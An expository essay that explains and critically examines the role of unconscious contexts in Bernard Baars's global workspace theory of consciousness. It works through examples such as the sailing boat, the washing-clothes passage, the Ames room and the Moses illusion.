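# Unconscious contexts in Baars's global workspace theory

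## Global workspace theory in outline

Global workspace theory, developed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in the 1980s, is an account of what consciousness does in the mind. Baars describes the brain as a large collection of unconscious specialists, and he identifies consciousness with a small central exchange through which any of them can send information to all the others. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, Baars (1988) built the theory from three constructs: specialised processors, the global workspace and contexts. A context is, roughly, a piece of knowledge, an expectation or an intention that shapes what a person experiences without being conscious at that moment.

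The design came from artificial intelligence. In an interview with Ramsøy in *Global Workspace Theory* (2005), Baars described a speech recogniser that Allen Newell's research group built in the 1970s. In it, many small language programs posted guesses about a sound on a shared "blackboard" and then voted on which was better. Baars himself connected this architecture with the evidence about consciousness.

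### From sound to report

Suppose a woman is reading at her kitchen table when her brother looks in and says that they have closed the bank. The sound goes first to specialised processors, unconscious systems that each do one kind of work. Some sort the noise into speech sounds, some find the words, and others work out the grammar and meaning. Meanwhile, other processors keep her upright and move her eyes along the line of print. The processors work quickly and in parallel, and she has no access to the details. Their speed comes with narrow specialisation, so a system that parses sentences can't help her recognise a face.

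After it has been analysed, the remark must still enter the workspace to become conscious. The workspace has room for only one consistent content at a time, and the sentence in her book, a half-formed thought about dinner and an ache in her neck are also candidates. Baars and Franklin (2003) describe the inputs as both competing and cooperating, because processors with compatible outputs can combine. Baars treats activation, the strength of a representation, as necessary but not sufficient for entry. If strength were enough, constant repetition should keep a stimulus in mind, but people stop noticing a sound that repeats predictably. He therefore adds that a conscious content must be informative, meaning that some uncertainty about it remains to be resolved. The brother's remark is new information, so it enters the workspace and replaces the sentence in the book.

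The global workspace is the exchange, and it then broadcasts whatever enters it to every processor that can use it. In the kitchen, one system retrieves the memory of a cheque the woman meant to pay in, another starts rearranging the afternoon's errands, and another puts together a reply. The processors "select themselves", as Baars puts it, without an executive to assign the jobs, much as volunteers come forward after an emergency appeal on television. If someone asks her a moment later what her brother said, she can answer because the systems for memory and speech received the message.

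This arrangement is Baars's answer to the old puzzle of why people can hold so little in immediate memory. They can hold about seven unrelated items, and only three or four if they cannot rehearse them, which is less than a pocket calculator can store. In the 1950s Donald Broadbent and others had listeners repeat aloud the speech arriving at one ear, and found that they noticed little more than a vague voice in the other. Broadbent explained the limit by proposing that attention is a filter that spares the brain from analysing everything. But Neville Moray then found that listeners could notice their own name in the ignored ear, so some system must already have identified it. In an experiment by Donald MacKay, listeners attended to a sentence about people standing near a bank while the word "river" or "money" arrived at the other ear, and the unattended word influenced which kind of bank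 they understood.

If the brain analyses ignored speech, filtering the input saves no processing, so Baars moves the filter to the output. A television station reads every wire report thoroughly but broadcasts only a little of the material. On his view, consciousness is selective in the same way, limiting what the brain distributes rather than what it analyses. The evidence that the brain analyses ignored speech thoroughly is weaker than the analogy implies. Baars himself points readers to a 1986 critique by Daniel Holender of this kind of finding, and Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, report that single words in unattended speech have an influence but the meaning of longer passages does not.

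### Telling conscious from unconscious

Testing any of this requires a way to decide what a person was conscious of. Baars counts a person as conscious of an event if they can say immediately afterwards that they were conscious of it and someone else can check the accuracy of the report. For example, someone who reports a banana when there is a banana, and not when there is an apple, meets this standard. The check is needed because people sometimes sincerely report experiences and intentions that they demonstrably did not have. The standard excludes dreams and subtle feelings that nobody can verify, but Baars would rather miss some experiences than credit people with ones they never had.

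An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 shows how much the conditions of report matter. He showed people a grid of letters for a fraction of a second. They insisted that they had seen all the letters but could name only three or four. When Sperling instead cued one random position after the letters had vanished, people could name the letter that had been there, so they must briefly have had access to the whole grid and lost it while they were still reporting. Because delay can make reports inaccurate in this way, Baars and McGovern include good conditions in the definition, above all minimal delay and freedom from distraction.

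Unconscious events are harder to identify. Baars and McGovern count an event as unconscious if some other effect, such as a change in task performance, shows that it is present, but the person does not claim to be conscious of it and cannot deliberately report it, act on it or avoid it. The last requirement comes from Larry Jacoby and Colleen Kelley, who proposed telling people to avoid a certain kind of answer. For example, a person might have to complete "Thomas Jeffer..." and "Norse..." quickly without mentioning a male. If the person still says "Jefferson", the fact that he was a man was plausibly not conscious in any way that the speaker could use. A sceptic can always reply that the event was conscious for an instant, too briefly to remember, and William James used similar reasoning to deny that unconscious mental processes exist. Baars and McGovern concede that the test establishes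 unconsciousness only for practical purposes. Contexts are unconscious by definition, so a sceptic can make the same reply to every experiment that claims to have found one.

Some experiences fall between conscious and unconscious. Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people groups of three words. In some groups, all three words were associated with a fourth, as "playing", "credit" and "report" are with "card". People could often tell which groups had such a word even when they could not name it. Baars and McGovern call such experiences "fringe conscious", meaning that people report them confidently and accurately but cannot describe any detailed content.

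With a working criterion for consciousness, Baars can treat it as a variable. In his method, contrastive analysis, he compares a conscious event with an unconscious one that resembles it as closely as possible and looks for what differs. One of his favourite examples is an imagery study by John Pani. People memorised an arbitrary shape and then judged which of two new figures was closer to it. Over as few as 18 trials, they reported being less and less conscious of the remembered shape, yet their accuracy did not fall. When Pani made the two figures harder to tell apart, the image tended to return to consciousness. Some representation of the shape evidently guided the judgement throughout, so the contrast isolates what changes when a representation stops being conscious but remains in use.

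Baars compares many such pairs to build a profile of conscious and unconscious processing. Conscious processing is slow and error-prone, and any conscious task interferes with any other. Multiplying 23 by 79 in the head is hard, although it is far simpler than the grammatical analysis that readers of this sentence perform without noticing. But conscious processing has a wide range and can relate things that have no prior connection. Michael Dawson and John Furedy used a tone, partly hidden in noise, to signal a moderate electric shock. People ordinarily learn the link within several trials, and their skin conductance then rises as soon as the tone sounds. A second group received the same tones and shocks, but the experimenters told them that the task was to detect tones and that the shock only marked the start of a new trial. That group never learned the link. Baars concludes that this sort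 of learning requires consciousness of the relationship as well as of the two events. The experimenters' instructions also determined which relationship people found.

The method's comparisons are not fully controlled, so the two members of a pair may differ in something besides consciousness. A practised skill, for instance, might be unconscious because the brain stores it in a different format. Baars admits this and relies on the number and variety of the contrasts to make up for doubts about any one of them.

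Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux have since turned the theory into a proposal about neurons, the global neuronal workspace, in which cells with long-distance connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex, do the broadcasting. Baars welcomes the work as a brain interpretation of his theory. But he told Ramsøy that the model was perhaps too simple, because it does not account for specific experiences of sight and sound, and that he favoured a view in which each sensory area of the cortex also broadcasts.

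Brain imaging fits the general idea. Baars (2005) reports in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* that Dehaene's group compared brain activity when people saw a written word and when a scrambled image masked it from awareness. The masked word activated only the visual areas that recognise words, while the seen word also set off activity across parietal and prefrontal regions. This leaves open whether the spread of activity is consciousness or merely gives other areas access to something already conscious. When Ramsøy raised this question, Baars answered that it was too early to expect any theory to state sufficient conditions for consciousness.

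### The theatre

Baars's best-known way of explaining his theory is to compare the mind to a theatre, a metaphor that *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) describes at length. The stage is working memory, the small store in which people rehearse a telephone number or picture the route home. Attention is a spotlight that leaves most of the stage dim, and only what it lights is conscious. The actors are the possible contents of consciousness, which compete for the spotlight. The audience, sitting in the dark, is a vast collection of unconscious memories, skills and routines that receive whatever is in the spotlight and use what they can of it.

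The playwright, director and scene-setters also work in the dark, behind the scenes, and everything the actors do in the light depends on them. They stand for contexts. Both the audience and the backstage crew are unconscious, but the audience receives information from the bright spot, while the crew influences what happens in it. Baars gives the example of passengers on a night flight who see the cabin tilt as the plane comes in to land, although they have no visual cue to which way the plane is pointing. The tilt comes from signals in their organs of balance, which alter what they see without being experienced as such.

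The separation is only partial. Baars adds that the director and playwright also listen to the performance and use what they hear to improve the next one. A conscious event can therefore change the contexts that shape later events.

Baars denies that his theatre is the "Cartesian Theatre" that Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne criticised, a single place in the brain where everything comes together, seemingly for a little person to watch. He agrees with them that such a theatre makes no sense. The watcher would explain nothing, because one would then have to explain the watcher's consciousness. Baars's model has no single point of convergence and no inner self watching, only an audience of processors, none of which is conscious.

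Baars retains an "observing self", meaning the executive systems, largely frontal, that receive conscious information and use it to interpret and control. In 2005 he suggested that full consciousness may not exist without them. He is not reintroducing a homunculus, since he describes these systems as unconscious and counts them among the contexts. But if consciousness depends on information reaching one particular set of systems, broadcasting it to the wider audience is not enough, and the theatre metaphor obscures this.

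### The problem of ambiguity

The woman in the kitchen never considered that her brother might have meant the bank of a river, though the sound of the word allowed it. Such ambiguity is normal in language. Baars notes that the Oxford English Dictionary devotes 75,000 words to the meanings of "set", yet a reader who sees "tennis: set" and then "jet: set" understands each in its proper sense with little difficulty. Phrases can be ambiguous too. In "old men and women", the women may or may not be old.

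Ambiguity also arises in perception, before meaning is involved. The *t* sounds in "tore", "motor" and "rot" differ physically, but English speakers hear the same consonant. In vision, a pattern of light and shade can fit several arrangements in depth, and people see just one partly because their visual systems assume that light comes from above. This is why a face lit from below can be unrecognisable.

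People experience very little of this. Even when an experimenter forces a conflict by showing incompatible pictures to the two eyes, one picture usually displaces the other from consciousness instead of blending with it. Content seems to have a settled meaning by the time it enters the workspace.

Baars uses contexts to explain why people usually experience a world full of local ambiguity as having one stable interpretation. Processors and a workspace do not explain this by themselves. A processor working alone has only its own fragment of information, which is ambiguous. Broadcasting can help with an ambiguity that a person has noticed, and Baars (2013) describes workspace architectures as recruiting many specialists to resolve "focal ambiguities". But the woman noticed no ambiguity in "bank", so there was none to broadcast. In Baars's account, contexts had settled the meaning before she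 was aware of the word, and she could not have said what had settled it.

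## What Baars means by a context

Baars defines a context as "a system that shapes conscious experience without itself being conscious at that time". Elsewhere in the same chapter, he describes it as an unconscious representation that influences a conscious one. Together, these descriptions set four conditions. A context must represent something, which means that it carries information about that thing. It must be active, since knowledge that is only stored influences nothing. It must affect some conscious content. And the person must not be conscious of the context while this happens, though they may have been conscious of it a second or decades earlier.

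Baars opens with the example of a short trip in a sailing boat. Outside the harbour the water is choppy, and at first the horizon seems to the passenger to swing up and down. She soon gets used to the motion, and on the way home the boat feels almost calm, although the wind and waves are as strong as before. When she steps onto the dock, the horizon briefly sways again.

According to Baars, parts of the nervous system constantly predict how the body will move in relation to gravity and the visible surroundings. When the predictions are right, the world looks stable. During the first minutes at sea, the passenger's nervous system still makes predictions suited to dry land, so they fail. After a while it predicts a regular roll, so the view looks steady on the water, but that prediction is wrong on the dock.

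This example meets all four conditions. The prediction is about motion, it is active at that moment, it alters how steady the horizon looks, and the passenger is not aware of predicting anything. She sees the land move even though she knows it is still, so the context here can't be her correct belief about the land.

### Why Baars puts contexts in the head

Baars uses "context" only for something inside the nervous system, whereas psychologists often use it for the physical surroundings of an event. He argues that the surroundings can affect experience only if the person represents them, and that the inner context preserves information from the past that the surroundings no longer supply. For example, two people can stand side by side on a dock with the same view, but only the one who has just come ashore will see the horizon sway.

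In a footnote, Baars allows that "context" may name a relation instead of a thing. He describes the visual system's assumption that light comes from above as "contextual with respect to" the apparent depth of craters in a photograph of the moon. If someone turns the photograph upside down, the craters look like hills, because the visual system still assumes the light comes from the top of the picture.

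Baars thinks it matters little whether we treat a context as a thing or a relation, but the relational reading is clearer. No representation is a context all the time or for every experience. At lunch, a woman may be consciously thinking that a shop closes at five. By half past four, she may no longer be conscious of this fact, but it may still partly explain why the traffic seems slow to her.

### Set, frames and attention

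Baars claims little originality for the idea. He says that Wilhelm Wundt, William James, Narziss Ach and other early psychologists already knew the observations behind it, and that later psychologists neglected them. He describes context as closely related to "set", the older term for a readiness to perceive or act in a certain way. But a set can be conscious. Someone asked to look out for a red car, for example, may repeat the request to herself as she watches the road. In Baars's terms, the set becomes a context only when she stops repeating the request and still notices red cars.

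Another precursor is the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation level theory, which Baars considers perhaps the best worked-out theory of context. On this theory, how intense something seems depends on the range of similar things the person has met before. The theory covers judgements as well as sensations. For example, an ordinary assault seems less serious to people after they have considered a case of mass murder.

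The most similar concepts in cognitive science are the "activated knowledge" that John Bransford studied and the "frames" of Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher. A frame is a structure that stores what is typical of a familiar kind of situation, such as a children's party, and fills in details that nobody has mentioned. Schemas and scripts are similar. Baars borrows freely from all this work but uses a separate term because none of the others requires the knowledge to be unconscious while it influences something conscious. A computer program can use a frame to infer that there was a cake at the party without any question of consciousness arising. A frame can also go unused in a person's memory for years, and during that time Baars would count it at most as a potential context, which some conscious event might later activate.

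The distinction between context and attention is less clear. Baars defines attention as the control of access to consciousness. On the boat, attention would determine whether the passenger notices the horizon or the conversation behind her, while the context determines how steady the horizon looks once she notices it. But Baars also says that some contexts help to select what a person perceives, and his glossary includes an "attentional context", which brings material to consciousness by, for instance, directing the eyes towards it. Contexts are therefore among the things that can control access to consciousness.

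### The kinds of context

The boat is an example of a perceptual context. Conceptual contexts are the assumptions a person takes for granted while thinking about something else. Anyone who reads that Johnny walked to the store and bought some ice cream assumes that the walk took minutes, not hours, and that Johnny had money. Neither assumption normally comes to mind. Baars extends the idea to the shared assumptions of a science.

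A person who notices a conceptual assumption can sometimes drop it at will, as some physicists did with the assumption that time is absolute. Perceptual contexts are harder to drop. The passenger can tell herself that the boat is moving, not the horizon, but she still sees the horizon move. Baars says it is unclear whether telling herself this helps her adjust.

Goal contexts represent a future state that the person is trying to reach, and Baars equates them with intentions. A goal context can bring a content to consciousness without changing what the experience is like. For example, the intention to recall a neighbour's surname may just cause the name to come to mind. "Shapes", in Baars's definition, therefore covers both altering a conscious content and bringing about one content rather than another.

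Finally, two people in conversation rely on a communicative context, the common ground that each takes the other to share. Baars's model case is an experiment that David Olson published in 1970. One child had to tell another, hidden behind a screen, where to find a gold star, which was always under a white, round block. The child said that the star was under the round block when the other blocks were also white but had different shapes, and under the white block when the others were also round but had different colours. The star and its block had not changed, so the wording must have depended on which alternatives the speaker thought the listener had to choose between.

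The result shows clearly that people describe a thing by contrast with its alternatives. It is weaker evidence for an unconscious context, because the other blocks were present and the speaker may have been looking at them. Olson also recorded what the children said, not what they experienced. Baars relies more on what the children left out. They shared a lot of knowledge about blocks, stars, colours and English, which the speaker could use without mentioning it.

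Baars draws a bolder hypothesis about thinking from this. People who have talked together for years can convey a lot with a word or a glance, and a person has lived with herself longer than with anyone else. Baars therefore suggests that she needs to be conscious only of whatever selects among the alternatives she already takes for granted, much as the child needed to say only "round" or "white". Olson's experiment doesn't test this, since what a speaker must say to someone else may differ from what she must be conscious of herself.

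### Hard cases

Alcohol in the blood is active and unconsciously changes what a drinker experiences, but it is not a context because it does not represent anything. Her unspoken expectation that wine will make her witty does represent something, and it could be a context even if the glass held no alcohol. The example also shows that Baars overstates his argument that contexts are in the head. Physical conditions can affect experience without anyone representing them, so the argument holds only for influences that work through information.

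The optics of the eye also affect everything a person sees, and Baars's definition should exclude them for the same reason. But Baars reports that the nervous system can adapt within a few days to goggles that turn the world upside down or into its mirror image, which people have worn in experiments since the 1890s. This learned correction is arguably a context, though the goggles, like the lens of the eye, are not.

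A useful way to tell a context from something like a lens is to ask whether it can be mistaken. The expectation that the deck will roll is mistaken on the dock, and the assumption that light comes from overhead is mistaken when we see the moon upside down. A lens may be the wrong shape for clear vision, but it can't be mistaken about anything. Baars does not offer this test, but his definition needs something like it for the word "representation" to exclude anything.

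A rule that a person could state but is not thinking of can count as a context, because Baars requires only that a context be unconscious at the time, not permanently out of reach. For example, a fluent speaker of English may know that "a" becomes "an" before a vowel sound, but when she reads "a apple", it looks odd to her before she thinks of any rule. Such a rule does not fit well with the criterion that Baars and McGovern proposed for unconscious events, which requires that the person be unable to report the event. She can report the rule as soon as someone asks, but being asked makes her think of it, so her answer cannot settle whether she was conscious of it a moment earlier. Her ability to state the rule also does not prove that the rule, in that form, made the phrase look odd, since young children often use such patterns correctly before they can state them.

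### The washing-clothes passage

One of Baars's own examples seems to conflict with his definition of a context as unconscious. It is a paragraph about a procedure that begins, "First you arrange items into different groups." In the rest of the paragraph, the next step may be to go somewhere else if there are no facilities, it is better to do too few things at once than too many, and the whole cycle will eventually have to be repeated. The vocabulary and grammar are simple, but most people can't make sense of the paragraph until they learn from a title that it is about washing clothes. Then it reads easily. But someone who has just read the title is conscious of it, so it is not obvious how the title can be an unconscious context.

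Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested the passage on 52 people in an experiment they published in 1972. According to the teaching site InThinking, everyone heard a tape recording of the passage at the same time, but their answer booklets differed. Eighteen people read beforehand that the paragraph would be about washing clothes, seventeen learned the topic only after hearing it, and seventeen never learned the topic. The participants rated their comprehension from 1 to 7 and then recalled as much of the passage as they could. Those who knew the topic in advance understood the passage better and recalled more of it, but learning the topic afterwards did not help.

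All three groups presumably knew how to wash clothes, but that knowledge helped only the people who had a reason to use it while listening. This is good evidence that dormant knowledge is not enough. A reminder at recall can't explain the advantage, because the people who learned the topic late had that reminder too.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was unconscious. Ratings and recall cannot show whether the listeners kept repeating "washing clothes" to themselves as the tape played. Baars's best reply is to distinguish the title from the knowledge it activates. He says that a conscious event, such as reading a section heading or walking into a room, can give access to a large body of knowledge that then works unconsciously. Hearing the title would be such an event. A listener who hears that one pile may be sufficient is unlikely to also be thinking about the capacity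 of washing machines, the separation of whites from colours and the fact that clean clothes get dirty again. That knowledge would be the context. This is plausible, given how little a person can be conscious of at once, but it is an inference from the theory, and Bransford and Johnson did not observe it.

### Is the definition too broad?

Baars applies the word "context" to a very wide range of things. In 1997, he gave as examples a map of space in the right parietal lobe and the philosophical assumptions that people bring to consciousness. In his 1988 book, the influences on a reader include a childhood decision to learn to tell "d" from "b". He also counts the constraints on mental imagery, such as the flat, elliptical shape of the field in which people picture things. It is hard to say what that shape represents, or how it could be mistaken. If nearly everything in the brain that precedes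 an experience is part of its context, then the claim that contexts shape experience means little more than that experiences have unconscious causes.

The specialised processors also seem to fit the definition, which strengthens the objection. Baars accepts the overlap. In his theory, a context is a stable coalition of these processors that is committed to one way of interpreting things and has gained privileged access to the global workspace. A group of processors that interprets one sentence after another in terms of laundry would qualify, but a processor that detects an edge and passes on the result would not qualify by itself.

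This narrows the idea, but it is unclear by how much, because Baars does not say how long a coalition must last to count as stable and gives no direct measure of privileged access. The objection is much weaker when someone who proposes a context specifies the representation, the experience it affects, and what the person would have experienced if the representation had been different. The sailing example meets this standard, since a passenger whose nervous system did not expect the dock to roll would see a steady horizon. If a man finds a stranger rude, "culture" does not meet the standard as an explanation, but an unconscious expectation about how far apart people stand when they talk might, because it implies that he would take no offence if the stranger stepped back.

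### Is the reasoning circular?

Nobody experiences a context directly, so each one has to be inferred from its effects. If the only evidence for a context in the kitchen is that the woman took "bank" to mean a financial institution, Baars's explanation is empty, because he could have explained the opposite result just as easily by supposing a different context.

Scientists infer many unobservable things from their effects, and such an inference is reasonable if the same hypothesis also predicts something else. On the boat, a learned prediction would explain both why the horizon comes to seem steadier at sea and why it then seems less steady on land. An experimenter can also produce the supposed context in advance. Bransford and Johnson decided who would know the topic before anyone heard the tape, so they did not have to infer who had the context from who understood the passage.

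Baars proposes two ways of detecting a context independently of the experience it is meant to explain. Experimenters can test for priming, where people process material related to the suspected context more easily, or look for surprise when an event violates the suspected expectation. Infants cannot describe the boundaries between the speech sounds they distinguish, but researchers have found such boundaries by measuring changes in heart rate, which Baars treats as a sign of surprise. He recommends using such measures more often with adults, because he sees little reason to trust what adults say about their own contexts. These measures are a better answer to the charge of circularity than they are evidence that contexts are unconscious, because a jump in heart rate is evidence that a person expected something else, but she may have been conscious of expecting it.

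These replies work for particular contexts but are less effective for Baars's most general claim, that there is no experience without context. He holds that the flow of contexts has no zero point, so an experimenter can never compare an experience that has a context with one that has none. Even the people who never learned the topic of the washing-clothes passage brought their knowledge of English to it, and probably some wrong guesses. An experiment can show that two contexts have different effects, but failing to find any context would never refute Baars, because he could always reply that the experimenter had looked for the wrong one.

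## How contexts form, compete and break down

Baars explains how contexts work in Model 2, the version of his theory that adds them to the processors and the workspace. In one of his examples, a graduate student finds that a book is missing from the library. Her visit can illustrate the whole model, from when a context starts to act to when it fails.

### How a context takes hold

Walking into the library is a conscious event, and its broadcast activates what the student knows about libraries, such as how the shelves are ordered and how loudly people talk. If this potential context wins over any rivals, it keeps shaping what she notices after she stops thinking about where she is. In Baars's view, calling up, changing and creating contexts is a major function of consciousness.

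Baars compares processors forming a context to a majority party in a legislature gradually learning to work together. He thinks some contexts may influence a content before it reaches the workspace, while others must respond to it through the workspace. He does not say how much happens by each route. A context that responds only after the broadcast can't explain why an ambiguous word already has a settled meaning when a person first becomes aware of it.

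Baars predicts that contexts are easiest to detect when they are new. Someone who meets a friend may be briefly aware of liking or resenting him. A few minutes later, that awareness is gone, but the attitude still affects the conversation. Psychologists could test this by questioning people at different points in a meeting, but Baars reports no such experiment.

### One experience, many contexts

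People can see a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, from above or from below, but never both ways at once. Baars says that nobody can think of two meanings of "book" at the same instant either. He compares the workspace, which admits only one consistent content at a time, to a newspaper that never contradicts itself in print. The comparison describes the limit more than it explains it, although broadcasting two incompatible interpretations would presumably set the processors working against each other.

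Many contexts can act at once because they all constrain the same content. In a crossword, only one word can go in each set of squares, but it must fit the clue, the number of squares and the letters that cross it. In the library, the student's wish to finish her degree, her knowledge of how libraries work and her visual system's assumption about where light comes from can all affect how she sees one shelf.

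Baars describes compatible contexts as nested, with the narrower ones depending on the broader. The search for the book is part of a research project, which is part of the degree. He calls all the contexts in force at a given moment the dominant context hierarchy, including perceptual and conceptual contexts as well as goals. Incompatible contexts at the same level compete, and when one ends, a rival can take its place. A man who starts a conversation because he is bored may be bored again when it ends.

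A room that Adelbert Ames designed shows two perceptual assumptions in conflict. The walls are trapezoids, but the room appears rectangular to someone who keeps still and looks with one eye. A person who walks from one side to the other seems to grow or shrink. The observer's visual system assumes that walls have a constant height and that people do not suddenly change size. In this room it can't keep both assumptions, and at first it keeps the one about the walls. According to Baars, if the observer then throws a few ping-pong balls at the walls and sees them bounce off at odd angles, he begins to see the room's true shape, and the person no longer seems to change size.

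This is good evidence that one unconscious assumption can replace another and change what a person sees. But Baars's model doesn't predict which assumption will dominate. If the observer had seen a crooked room from the start, Baars could have said that the assumption about people was dominant.

Baars also says that people can hold contradictory beliefs as long as the contradiction stays unconscious. This fits his claim that incompatible contexts compete, provided that they compete only over the same experience. A woman could believe that her brother is careless and also that he is reliable, and each belief could influence her on different occasions. The contradiction would matter only when both beliefs bore on the same thought, such as whether to lend him the car.

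Some contexts also need occasional conscious help to stay in force. Baars cites an example from James Reason's collection of absent-minded errors. A man had decided to give up sugar on his cornflakes but sprinkled it on as usual. In Baars's interpretation, most of breakfast ran automatically, but the man had to be conscious of his new plan at the moment when it differed from the old habit. He was thinking of something else at that moment.

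### The missing book

The student reaches the shelf and the book isn't there. Her expectation has failed, but she still wants to read the book, so she can look for another copy. If there isn't one, she may find the information somewhere else. If nobody has the information, she may have to change the project, and if the project fails, Baars suggests, she may end up selling life insurance. At each stage she gives up only the context that has failed and rebuilds from the one above it.

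Baars describes the hierarchy as confining change to the lowest possible level. Changing a higher level is more disruptive because everything below depends on it. The student loses only an afternoon to the missing book, but if she ran out of money for the degree, she would have to reconsider the project, the search and perhaps where she lived.

Baars also proposes that a surprise breaks the failed context up into the processors that composed it. Some of their information becomes conscious, which allows other processors to help with the repair. With practice, the new arrangement becomes routine and starts to act as a context itself. The surprise also tends to drive out whatever the person was conscious of before, because that content depended on the failed context. Heart rate, blood flow and sweating change in ways that resemble emotional upset.

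This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test without a way of telling how high in the hierarchy a context is. If the student abandoned her degree over one missing book, Baars could say that the loss must have reached a high level. He suggests that the strength of the bodily reaction may depend on how deep the violation goes. An experimenter could test this by asking people to rank their goals and assumptions in advance and then violating some of them. The missing book causes both surprise and frustration, so the experimenter would also have to separate the two. If the student had found the book with a banknote between its pages, she would have been just as surprised, but none of her goals would have been frustrated.

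### Becoming aware of an assumption

The story in which Johnny walks to the store for ice cream relies on assumptions that readers rarely notice. Baars rewrote it to violate them. In his version, it is a hot day in December. Johnny walks for three hours to the store, completely broke and not very hungry, buys a gallon of ice cream and eats to his heart's content. He then takes a snow cone home to his mother. These details tend to make readers think that a man with no money can't buy anything and that a snow cone would melt long before he got home.

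Baars calls this process, in which part of a context becomes conscious because something has strongly violated it, decontextualization. The assumptions come from the reader, not the sentences, since an Australian would see nothing odd about a hot day in December. The story is a demonstration, and Baars did not measure what readers became aware of. Some may have noticed only that something was wrong, without becoming aware of the assumption.

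Assumptions in science seem much harder to bring to mind. Baars quotes Einstein's remark that the assumption that time is absolute had been "anchored in the unconscious" of physicists. He wonders whether this is because scientists are emotionally attached to their assumptions or because a complex body of knowledge makes the alternatives harder to see, but doesn't settle the question.

Baars also claims that nobody can become fully conscious of a context while it is acting as one. He compares the attempt to a dog chasing its own tail. Someone who thinks about how long it takes to walk to a shop relies on other assumptions, such as how fast people walk, and if she examines those, she will rely on still others. She can also be conscious of only one part of the context at a time.

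This is a good argument that some context always remains unconscious, but it doesn't show that an assumption stops affecting a person's understanding when she notices it. The reader who has just thought "but shops are usually nearby" is still using that knowledge to find the three-hour walk strange. By Baars's definition, the assumption is no longer a context because she is conscious of it, but it may affect her understanding just as it did before.

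### The Moses illusion

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Erickson and Mattson reported this in 1981, and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion. Baars adds that people can repeat the question accurately and still not notice the wrong name, but they notice at once if the name is Nixon. He concludes that people become conscious of a violation of context only when it is strong.

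The error rates vary with the method. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the original experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people gave the mistaken answer to 52.3% of the four faulty questions, even though they had been warned that some questions might be faulty. The rate fell to 26.5% when people instead judged whether statements were true, with the wrong name placed at the beginning. In a third experiment, the illusion disappeared with unrelated names such as Nixon.

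Speckmann and Unkelbach again give 52.3% for the other names in that experiment, which may be a slip. A table in Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists 35.8% for the standard questions, 33.2% for substitutes with similar meanings and 13.5% for substitutes with similar sounds. The table also includes a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, in which people missed 29% of closely related substitutes and 16% of less related ones. This fits Baars's account, and it avoids the problem of the missing book because experimenters can choose how similar the names are before anyone answers.

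Politeness and lack of effort can't account for most of the illusion. To test whether people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. The students still gave the mistaken answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In later experiments, people could win or lose money on their answers, but this reduced the illusion only slightly.

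A more serious rival is the partial-matching hypothesis, developed by Lynne Reder and colleagues, which holds that people compare a question only roughly with what they remember. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people miss the substitution, whereas they notice Nixon. This explanation needs no hierarchy of contexts. Baars's theory is compatible with partial matching, which could be how the processors check an incoming sentence, so the Moses illusion gives little support to the distinctive parts of his model.

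A recent replication also suggests that people notice weak violations to some degree. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 people five seconds to answer each question while holding a pattern of crosses in memory. The participants then answered again without a time limit. They were right about only 20.4% of the faulty questions at first, and 35.9% after reflection. But their average confidence in their initial wrong answers to these questions was 72.1%, compared with 90.3% for correct answers to the ordinary versions. Leaving out "don't know" answers, which counted as wrong, made little difference.

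Something about the wrong name seems to have registered even when people did not identify the mistake. This resembles the "fringe" experiences that Baars and McGovern described, in which a person has an accurate feeling but can't say what it is about. If people had such a feeling here, a violated context can affect consciousness without becoming a detailed conscious content, and Baars's contrast between unnoticed and conscious violations is too simple.

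### What could carry a context in the brain

A context can last for a second or for decades after the event that evoked it, so a single mechanism is unlikely to maintain all contexts.

Sustained neural firing could carry a context for a few seconds. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that keep firing while the animal remembers something it can no longer see. Researchers still dispute how continuous this firing is, because averaging many trials can make brief bursts look like steady activity. These experiments also test memory for something the animal needs to keep in mind, which in a person would often be conscious. They show that firing can preserve information, but not that it does so unconsciously.

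Another possibility is that recent activity temporarily changes the strength of connections between neurons, so that they respond differently to the next input even if they have been quiet in the meantime. Researchers call this "activity-silent" memory. In some experiments with people, the measurable trace of a remembered item faded, and a magnetic pulse to the brain or an irrelevant flash of light brought it back. Critics reply that the neurons may have been firing all along, too weakly or sparsely for the equipment to detect. The idea suits contexts because such a change would have no effect until it had something to shape. It also raises a question about Baars's requirement that a context be active, since a changed connection is active only in the sense that it alters what happens next.

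Baars adopts an older argument from Evgeny Sokolov for the existence of some such trace. People stop reacting to a repeated tone, but they react again if any feature of it changes. Even a softer tone revives the reaction, which should not happen if they were merely tired of responding. The nervous system must therefore keep a fairly detailed record of the tone after people stop noticing it. The argument does not show whether neural firing or altered connections preserve that record.

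Lasting contexts, such as the assumption that light comes from above, presumably depend on long-term connections. Few neuroscientists doubt that learning changes these connections, but it is uncertain whether they are enough to make a context. In the washing-clothes experiment, dormant knowledge was not enough. A temporary change may be needed to bring that kind of knowledge into use, while the assumption about light seems to work whenever a person's eyes are open.

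In 2005, Baars proposed more specifically that the visual pathway running along the lower part of the brain produces the contents of sight, such as colours and objects, while maps in the parietal cortex, higher up, supply the space in which people see them. Some of these maps represent where things are relative to the viewer, and others where things are relative to each other. Nobody experiences the maps themselves, so they would be contexts.

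Baars's evidence comes from unilateral neglect, a disorder in which people ignore one side of space, usually the left, after damage to the opposite side of the brain. A patient may eat only the food on the right half of a plate. Baars argues that people who lose part of a content system, such as the ability to see colour, generally notice the loss. People with neglect often do not, and he suggests that this is because the damage has destroyed the expectations they would need to notice what is missing. Some believe that their left leg belongs to someone else and try to throw it out of bed. They can still see the leg, so Baars concludes that they have lost the context that let them recognise it as their own.

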